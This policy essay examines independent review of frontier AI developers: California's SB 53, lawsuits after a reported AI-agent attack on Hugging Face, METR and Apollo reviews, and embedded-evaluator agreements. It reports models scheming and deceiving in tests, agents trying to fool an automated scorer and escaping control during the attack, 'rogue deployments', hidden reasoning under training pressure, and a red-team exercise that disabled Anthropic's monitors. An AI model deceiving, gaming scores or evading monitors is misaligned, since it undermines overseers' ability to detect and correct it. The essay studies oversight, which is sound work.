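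Anthropic and OpenAI each keep their voluntary safety policy separate from the document they write to meet legal requirements. Whatever the motive, this separation may already give them some protection, because it could let them argue that their more ambitious promises are not part of the framework that the state enforces.

SB 53 can't fully explain the vague wording, though. California enacted the law in September 2025, after the Seoul commitments and OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, so companies were already avoiding firm promises before the state could fine them under it for breaking one.

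The first public dispute over the law shows what developers may fear. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and so SB 53, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group would have had less to accuse OpenAI of if the company had promised less. Nolan (2026) reported that a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

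Legislators can reduce this effect by setting a minimum. If a statute requires every large developer to consult a qualified outsider before specified decisions, a company gains nothing by leaving the duty out of its framework. The state could still enforce promises that go further, with lower fines for lapses that a company reports promptly. SB 53 sets no such minimum for outside input, and it lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

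### The lawsuits against developers

Companies can face legal consequences for their safety statements even without a law written for AI. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

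The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies partly on OpenAI's statements about itself. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It calls these statements misleading and claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its introduction describes assurances about containment and monitoring but does not accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise to consult outsiders. OpenAI's published policies contain few firm promises of that kind.

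The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 might still matter in the case, because the competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful. The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise by the company. The state argues that the testing endangered the public, and it could argue much the same against a company that had never published a safety policy. If that claim succeeds, developers will have less to gain from not publishing one.

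IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the penalty at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 cases each counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, which could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and asks for an order changing how the company works. No court has ruled on the claims.

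Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If he won, OpenAI would have to accept the oversight while Anthropic, Google and Meta remained free to decline it. OpenAI has raised a related objection to California's suit. A spokesperson quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) said the state appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

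In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits ask a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together.

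## What independent reviewers have changed, and what their reviews cost

A law requiring every developer to consult outsiders is worth having only if the advice changes what developers do. Up to August 2026, non-government reviewers several times got a developer to correct a document or re-examine its own evidence. They also told the public much that it would not otherwise have known. No published case clearly shows their advice stopping or delaying a release, or keeping a model out of internal use, though one comes close.

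### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to test an early version for sabotage and deception. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, the safety report that developers release with a new model. Apollo found that the early version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Apollo objected to how often the model schemed when deception would help it reach a goal, though it did not think this version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

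Anthropic called the increase since its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model "highly concerning", but doubted that the tests showed how much risk the new model posed. Most of the tests included instructions to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used ordinary instructions to be a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic blamed much, but not all, of the behaviour on a fault that made early versions obey harmful instructions too readily. It believes it largely fixed this fault later in training, partly by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out.

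Anthropic would probably have made that fix without Apollo. It writes that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had already seen, and it lists the same obedience among its most concerning findings. Apollo's warning may have added urgency, but Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the tests that the warning prompted anything.

Anthropic did not exactly overrule Apollo either, because the version it released was not the one Apollo had advised against. But it had no Apollo test results for the final version, and inferred from similar scenarios that this version behaved roughly like its other models. A commenter on Obsolete's article about Anthropic's safety commitments found it strange that the company had not hired Apollo again for the final version. A second round of tests would have answered the question that mattered most for the release. Anthropic's account of the tests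 doesn't say whether staff were using the early version for real work when Apollo gave its advice.

A developer could promise to consult outsiders, receive alarming advice about an early version, and then release a later version the outsiders had never seen. The promise would prevent this only if it covered the version the developer intends to use or release.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

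METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk is better evidence of influence, because METR recorded what changed. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both already in use, posed very little risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared a draft with METR on 20 August 2025 and, shortly afterwards, an internal team's draft review of it. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the argument depended on.

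One of these assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model for writing about bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing about them but still have them. Anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning would then be misled. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later discussed the problem publicly.

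This is the clearest case of an outsider's question changing what a developer believed about its own model. Anthropic's internal reviewers might eventually have asked the same question, but the company had already given a reassuring answer and apparently checked that answer only because METR pressed.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Anthropic probably resolved more than 11 issues, because METR added some new ones between versions. METR also recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on the chain of thought, and Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models. If Anthropic took those steps, the review changed how it trains models. The review did not change the main conclusion that the risk from both models was low, because METR agreed with it, and there is no sign that Anthropic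 used either model differently afterwards.

METR disclosed weak points in the review. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4. It had permission to interview employees privately to check the company's answers, but had managed to speak to only one by the time it published.

The pattern was similar in 2026, when METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and one that Anthropic shared on 3 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later version, and wrote a separate review of each so that readers could compare them. METR still found several places in the later version where the reasoning was not strong enough.

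METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of enabling a catastrophe, but added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers who advise before a release don't have that evidence. They would have to be more cautious or ask the developer for more tests, so the company would probably find their advice less comfortable than a review written afterwards.

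On 8 May METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic again planned changes, and METR again wrote two reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it can do all of the work. The report covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither it nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic also had by then.

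OpenAI has also taken METR's advice on its methods. METR's *Updates* lists an October 2025 summary of its recommendations on the safety experiments for gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly downloadable models, and of OpenAI's follow-up.

### Models and monitors inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined companies instead of individual releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. The report concludes that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to become more worrying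 within months.

Each of the four companies received a private report before METR published its findings in May. The public report mostly informed outsiders. None of the companies appears to have announced that it changed a release or stopped an internal use because of the public report, although the private reports may have had effects that nobody has described.

A smaller exercise inside Anthropic was more likely to change a safeguard. A METR researcher spent three weeks with access to internal systems, posing as a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, but the same monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately with access to the researcher's notes. METR concluded that the monitors would be very difficult for current models to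 beat because these models do most of their hard thinking in writing.

Specific weaknesses in a monitor are easier to act on than a general warning, and an Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, so somebody at the company presumably wanted to fix what METR found. METR's progress report doesn't specify which weaknesses Anthropic repaired. If Anthropic did repair them, METR deserves much of the credit, because it described several of them as novel.

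These reviews did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. METR's assessment of the four companies ended on 16 March, before the activity that led up to the attack began in May. METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. Agents running on that model took part in the attack in July, but the attack came mainly from a different model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as an internal research prototype never intended for release, so a review tied to releases would not have covered it.

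### After the attack on Hugging Face

About two weeks after the attack, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their report on 26 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

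OpenAI decided what METR would investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists several matters outside its scope, including earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore explain what the agents had done, but OpenAI had not asked it whether the company's fixes were good enough.

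METR's reviewers changed the evidence used in the investigation. In its first report to OpenAI, METR raised questions about how the company had assembled the data, and in its second it pointed out gaps. OpenAI invited the team back each time and provided more data, including a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI says that the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI has since improved its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions and is working to keep models under test isolated from the internet. OpenAI would surely have made similar changes anyway, because its agents had broken into another company and it had failed to notice for about a week. It had also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help identify changes. Nothing published links a particular safeguard to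 METR or Redwood.

The public learned much more from them. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the investigators counted about 700 agents in the attack, when people had believed there were one or two. The investigators also found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Journalists had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but the agents had already found a way to produce those. This finding came too late for Hugging Face, but other companies could use it, because a developer that designs its next safeguard around the wrong motive may protect the wrong thing.

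### How long reviews take

Outside review can delay a decision only if the developer waits for it. None of the reviews in the table is known to have delayed a release.

| Review | Time taken | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 69 days from receiving the draft to publication | Both models already in use |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Review published 29 days after the date of the first version | Weeks after release |
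| *Frontier Risk Report* | 92 days from the start of the assessment to publication | Not tied to a release |
| Test of Anthropic's monitors | Three weeks' work for one researcher | Monitors already in use |
| Hugging Face investigation | Six days on site; 28 days from first visit to publication | After the attack |

The longer figures exaggerate how long a developer would have to wait. METR spent part of the 69 days waiting for Anthropic's answers while both sides revised their documents, and this was the first review of its kind. The Hugging Face investigation took twenty working days from first visit to published report, although it covered an enormous amount of material. A notice period of twenty working days looks feasible for a focused review if the developer has the evidence ready on the first day, but it would have been too short for the pilot, which took close to fifty.

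A developer that doesn't want to wait may also give reviewers less to work with, such as an early version of a model that it continues to train while they test it. In 2023, OpenAI gave METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, early versions of GPT-4, but not the final version or the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). OpenAI acknowledged in its system card, which METR quotes, that the released model had improved in ways relevant to some of the tests. Apollo had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4 two years later. These reviews caused the developers little delay, but they could not show whether the released models were safe.

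### Staff time and money

No developer seems to have published how many hours its employees spend on an outside review, but the available descriptions suggest that the work is substantial. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) quotes Anthropic as saying that working with METR in 2023 required "significant science and engineering support". Stein-Perlman did not understand why it should be difficult to let an evaluator query a model, at least without deeper access. METR thanked employees who had put substantial effort into the process for the *Frontier Risk Report*, which had no established template. OpenAI's staff had to collect data for the Hugging Face team while their own investigation was still running.

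Reviews take time from the people who know most about the model's risks, who are busiest just before a launch or after an accident. Later reviews should take less of their time as companies learn which documents reviewers want. A company that waited until each review began to collect those documents would spend as much time on every review as on the first.

METR charged OpenAI nothing for the Hugging Face investigation, but estimates that it used about $400,000 of free API credits, which pay for running a company's models. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which summarises METR's tax filing, lists total expenses of $8.2 million for 2024. The credits were worth as much as METR spent in about 18 days that year. They probably cost OpenAI less than their listed price, but METR would have found it a serious burden to pay for such work itself.

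METR's budget is growing quickly. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But donors may pay out the commitments over several years, and METR will spend part of the money on its own research.

Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, said its central constraint was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising limited recruitment partly because of the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. Frontier developers often want to hire the people best able to examine them. New donations help METR compete for these people, but they can't quickly produce enough experienced reviewers for every important decision at every large developer. A duty to consult that took effect for all large developers at once would probably lead to waiting lists or hurried reviews.

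METR says it takes no payment from AI companies and now also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes had earlier said it was open to such donations within limits. METR still depends on the companies for free use of their models, so a developer that disliked its findings could make its work more expensive by ending that free access.

### Leaks

When a developer shares secrets with a reviewer, those secrets can also be stolen from the reviewer. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own on 31 August.

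In March 2026 a METR researcher set up an application on a personal server, and a flaw silently disabled its login. An attacker found it, stole a key for using public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first because its normal tests also use huge amounts of computation and it wasn't billed for the credits. The key gave no access to unreleased models.

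In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models scanned METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a route to a database of unpublished evaluation data, where someone had mistakenly put output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same part of the system, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

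METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems. No published account shows a non-government review leaking a developer's secrets, but that is evidently due partly to luck. METR's success also raises the stakes, because a reviewer that works with four competing companies would be a more valuable target than any one company's consultant.

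Developers can reduce the risk of theft by letting reviewers read the most sensitive material on the developer's own systems, so that reviewers don't have to keep copies. The Hugging Face investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and the researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors worked inside that company. But reviewers who read material on the developer's systems depend on the developer for every document they open.

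### Reviews that nobody hears about

The public mostly sees reviews that developers agreed to and allowed to be published. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. In May 2024 Stein-Perlman concluded that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, and that other evaluators seemed to have little access before release. The public learned of Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic chose to publish it. Fortune (2025) noted that critics were then faulting Google and OpenAI for publishing safety reports on new models late or not at all.

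In an invented example, developers commission twenty reviews, and five find a serious fault. The developers publish all fifteen favourable reviews but only two of the five that found a fault. Readers then see serious faults in two of seventeen reviews, or 12%, when the true rate is 25%, so they would think the models safer than they are.

Published reviews also cover an unusual group of companies. Every single-company review on METR's list is of Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in the *Frontier Risk Report*, and xAI does not appear among the companies METR has reviewed. A count of unfavourable reviews leaves out any developer that never lets reviewers in.

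Outside advice has rarely changed a release in the published cases, but unpublished reviews could have changed some too. If an executive cancelled a launch after private advice, the company would have little reason to announce it. We therefore can't tell from the published cases how often outside advice changes a release.

Reviewers' need to be invited back affects even the reviews they publish. METR acknowledges that its relationships with the companies affected the *Frontier Risk Report*. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important. When writing about Hugging Face, METR knew that its report might discourage developers from calling in investigators after the next accident. It stands by its findings in both reports.

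A legal duty to accept reviews would weaken this pressure, because the reviewer would no longer need the company's goodwill to get access. METR had no such duty to rely on, so its terms for the *Frontier Risk Report* let any company withdraw without explanation before approving the use of its non-public information. All four companies that METR named stayed to the end, but readers would not know if a fifth had taken part and left.

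## Whether voluntary promises of outside access are kept

METR gained access to all four companies because each agreed to it. A law requiring outside access matters less if developers reliably keep their promises to provide it. Developers have made such promises publicly since 2023, and two chief executives made a more specific one in September 2026.

### The White House and Seoul promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The first commitment was to have both staff and outsiders "red-team" models, which means attacking them to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

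In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point for an indicator if it had published enough by the end of 2024 to show that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

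A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Only one of the eight commitments concerned public reporting, so a company could have kept the others without telling anyone, and it might have good security reasons to say little about how it protects its weights. The method can also give too much credit for outside testing, because external red-teaming counts as a single indicator. A company that gave several groups months with a model earns the same point as one that documented a much smaller exercise.

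The original wording also left a large gap because it covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current best. A company slightly behind the leader could have released one model after another without any outside testing and still kept its promise. When the second group of companies joined, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

Wang and colleagues mainly object that nobody set up a way to check compliance. More than two years after the commitments were made, they could not tell from public information what many companies had done, or whether the commitments had changed anything. They suggest that companies publish a report on their actions about six months after making a commitment.

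Whether Google kept the Seoul commitments of May 2024 is publicly disputed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. In August, about 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of violating the commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The Seoul text can't settle the dispute because it sets no deadline for publishing test results on a particular model and leaves outside evaluation to the company's judgement.

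### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Both companies were under pressure at the time. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face had helped lead an Anthropic researcher to resign, and the researcher's warnings about AI had reached lawmakers.

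"Employee-like access" is imprecise, since employees of a large company don't all see the same things, but it is much easier to check than "where appropriate". Observers can ask whether an evaluator can read the code, search the training records, question an engineer and follow discussions on the company's internal chat.

#### Accenture's work for Anthropic

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

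Anthropic also said it expects embedded evaluators to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees, so that they can check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

Accenture has commercial reasons to be lenient. It helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and it has a joint business group with Anthropic that Tom's Guide traces to a partnership announced in December 2025. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they might make it harder for their colleagues to win or keep clients.

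Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledges that paying for its own evaluation is not ideal and says pooled or government funding would be better. If several developers paid into a common fund, an evaluator would have less to fear from displeasing any one of them. But pooled funding would solve only part of the problem, because Accenture would still have its joint business with Anthropic.

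Accenture offers scale. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, whereas METR took six months to raise commitments of about $71 million. A large consultancy could probably take on technical work that small non-profits lack the staff to do. Anthropic would still need someone without Accenture's commercial ties to judge whether its conclusions are sound.

#### OpenAI's principles for assessors

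Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that on 22 September OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but there is less reason to delay a finding that management ignored a warning, because attackers could not use it.

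### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Before OpenAI had announced any embedded evaluators, it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October and said they concerned alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators.

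OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. It did not specify the breach, saying it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

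The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information and believe OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext. They published an open letter to the company's safety leadership on 8 October. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property and invited OpenAI to send the three any specific concerns in writing.

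All three had recently criticised AI development in public. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes Korbak as saying he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development.

This history makes retaliation plausible but doesn't establish it, because employees who criticise their employer can also break its confidentiality rules. OpenAI has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge, and the researchers can't easily prove they shared nothing they shouldn't have. Mowshowitz writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but few of them could have seen the internal investigation.

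The dismissals matter for outside access even if OpenAI's account is correct, because embedded evaluators learn a great deal from talking to employees. Employees who think they might lose their jobs over a conversation will say less. In their letter, the researchers warned that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal. They urged OpenAI to stay committed to outside researchers and to talking openly with them. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with assessors.

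Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI did not, and METR was among the evaluators it announced in November.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic brought METR in a month before OpenAI did and gave it employee-like access. It announced the arrangement on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's pledge. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that the company can't veto what the six METR employees publish.

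Anthropic had earlier wanted more control over publication, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that it had recently become more open. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and let evaluators disclose limits on their access. METR said its report on Anthropic would describe the scope of its work and any limits on it, according to Reuters.

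METR had worked under tighter terms on its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. METR looked at whether the model could speed up AI research but did not assess its alignment. The October agreement lets METR examine risks and company practices much more broadly.

Anthropic has kept its pledge with METR, but not yet with its other evaluators. It is developing three levels of access:

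- At the first level, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions.
- At the third, they have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

METR is at the third level, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the first. SecureBio published a pilot review of one Risk Report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access. The company is also in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

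Six people can cover only part of a large company's work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. METR is also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems, which adds to its workload.

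### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge and on the day California sued the company, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI calls them the first phase of its embedded assessments. They focus on models in training and internal use.

According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which OpenAI calls subversion. It will examine whether training encouraged subversion, whether demanding tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will have access to selected unreleased models, earlier versions saved during training, training data and records of suspicious behaviour.

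In an alignment assessment, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. The two have only preliminarily agreed to another assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which Mother Jones noticed, that the alignment assessment would cover less than METR had proposed in October. METR had ideally wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

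The non-profit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Transluce can read models' raw chains of thought and use some of its own tests.

Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models. It will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down.

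| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Covert subversion and whether OpenAI would detect it | One large training run; monitors, agreed only preliminarily | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
| Duration | Unclear | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
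| Who decides on further access | Anthropic | OpenAI, which may withhold information | OpenAI and METR agree on access | OpenAI; Transluce may publish refusals | Unclear |
| Contact with staff | Direct, under Anthropic's description of embedded evaluators | Approved staff; OpenAI must be told about others | Unclear | Approved researchers | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | None; METR takes no money from AI companies | Unclear | None, for the same reason | None; OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment | Unclear |
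| Redaction rights | Narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, without results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |
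| Escalation | METR may dispute redactions publicly | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | To executives, then a board committee, or to the committee directly | OpenAI's dispute procedure |

Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistaken remark published, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true remark out of the report by not confirming it, if Apollo has no other way to prove it. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

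### Findings about models that stay inside

Transluce will study at least one internal-only model, but it can publish findings only about released models.

In an invented example, Transluce examines OpenAI's tests on four released models and one internal model. The tests catch deception in all four released models but miss it in the internal one. The public report could describe only the four successes. Readers would know that results from the internal model were restricted, because Transluce has disclosed the restriction, but they couldn't tell whether the tests had failed on that model, since Transluce would have to omit the result even if they had succeeded.

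OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep results on unreleased models from its rivals. But the restriction also covers internal prototypes like the one that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

Transluce will still give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could press executives to change how they use an internal model. OpenAI could also have let Transluce say publicly whether its findings on internal models were worse than those on released ones, without describing the models.

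This restriction is less explicit in some pilots. One of Apollo's two reports will cover internal deployment, so the public may learn something about internal use from it, subject to redactions.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Transluce says the access in its pilot with OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff will see selected tests and a handful of models, and OpenAI will decide on any request for more. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Those disclosures will help outsiders judge the pilot but won't make up for evidence that Transluce never sees.

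Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That may discourage the very employees who want to report something their managers would rather keep quiet, especially after October's dismissals.

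Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. He has a personal dispute with the company, but the published terms support his point about access.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't yet on the approved list and seek formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims being examined.

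As OpenAI says, no industry standard exists, but it didn't need one to judge whether it had kept its own promise of employee-like access. Anthropic had also said in September that there was no standard, yet within a month it gave METR much broader access.

The better defence is that OpenAI is starting cautiously. METR had two security incidents this year, and giving four organisations broad access at once is riskier than starting with a single long-standing partner. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but they haven't finalised the details. OpenAI would be easier to believe if it had presented the pilots as a step towards Altman's pledge and set a date for fulfilling the rest of it.

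OpenAI linked the pilots to the White House Accord rather than to the September pledge, ITPro reported. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the pilots meet OpenAI's commitments under the Accord, but takes the company's silence about the pledge as a sign that it is retreating. The Accord asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator, so a company could satisfy it with far less access than an employee has. The pilots were valuable and no law required them, but by the end of November OpenAI had not done what Altman promised.

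The evaluators accepted less access than they wanted. On 29 September Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing requires the same level of access as an employee has. Seven weeks later it signed an agreement that lets OpenAI withhold information and choose which staff Apollo may interview. An evaluator that insists on full access may get none, and the public would then know even less. This gives the developer most of the bargaining power, unless several evaluators refuse the same terms together.

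### Does anyone have to hear the advice first?

None of the published terms require Anthropic or OpenAI to hear from an evaluator before continuing training, releasing a model or starting to use one internally. The agreements mostly determine what evaluators can see and say.

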